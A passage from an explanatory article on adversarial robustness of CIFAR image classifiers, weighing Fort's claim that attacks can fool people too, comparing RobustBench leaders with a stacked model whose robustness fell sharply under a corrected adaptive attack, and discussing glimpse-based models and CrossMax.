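He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see as well. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people took an attacked house for a road and an attacked sea for a mountain, just as the model had.

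This could be a real problem with the usual test. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to make out even before an attack, and shifting pixel values by 8/255 in the right places might change what people see in an ambiguous one. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and Fort says only that it happens "not infrequently". He doesn't report what the audience saw in the original pictures, or in pictures attacked through a different model. To change the conclusion, ambiguous pictures would have to account for a large share of the successful attacks, and the same allowance would have to be made for the adversarially trained models in the comparison.

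The argument is also in some tension with his blog post, where he rejected the idea that someone with full access to a person's visual system could find small changes that make a cat look like a rocket. A house that becomes a road within a limit of 8/255 is a milder case, but it suggests that small changes can sometimes mislead people too.

### The adversarially trained models kept their lead

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lists a lower figure if someone has found a stronger attack. The table compares the leaderboard's top models, as of early April 2026, with the stacked model. All figures are for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

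| Model and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best stacked model without adversarial training, original test | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Best stacked model with adversarial training, original test | 78.13% | 51.28% |
| Demonstration model, original attack | 62% | 48% |
| Demonstration model, corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's 54-layer model, his own attack | – | over 20% (preliminary) |
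| Leading adversarially trained model | 73.71% | 42.66% |

The two leading models are the same ones that Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped to overtake in 2024. The CIFAR-10 leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data. It was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 leader on 50 million. Fort estimated that his method needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation, but that saving matters little if most of the robustness is missing.

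The second-placed model on each list has a sounder basis than the stacked model, and a stronger attack lowered its score by only two or three points. Both models add a filter to the leading model to remove small variations in its internal features. The filtered CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% under an attack with BPDA. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%. The filter also made these models look better than they were, but only slightly, whereas the stacked model lost 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

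### Copies of a whole picture and separate fixations

All four copies in the stack show nearly the whole picture. A shift of 3 pixels moves a 32-pixel picture by about 9% of its width, so most of the content stays in every copy. An attacker can therefore influence all the copies at once by changing almost any pixel. Broad changes in brightness also survive the reduction in size. In this respect, the stack is closer to the cortical model of Vuyyuru and colleagues, which samples one fixation point at several scales, than to a model that fixates on the fox's head and then its tail.

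Glimpses from separate places share few pixels. In the linear calculation, this helps against an L2 budget or a patch but not against an L∞ budget, the only kind in these tests. Neither the original experiments nor the re-test included crops, a fixation policy or a patch attack, so the fall to 11% doesn't show how well a model that combines glimpses would do.

The gradient problem, however, would carry over to models that combine glimpses. CrossMax works on any set of predictions, including those from separate glimpses, and a median over glimpses would leave most of them out of the attacker's gradient, just as it leaves out most layers. If the model also chose its fixation points at random, it would combine the two features that made the original evaluation misleading. A fair test would first attack a version with fixed crops and a plain average, then try the same perturbations on the model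 with CrossMax.
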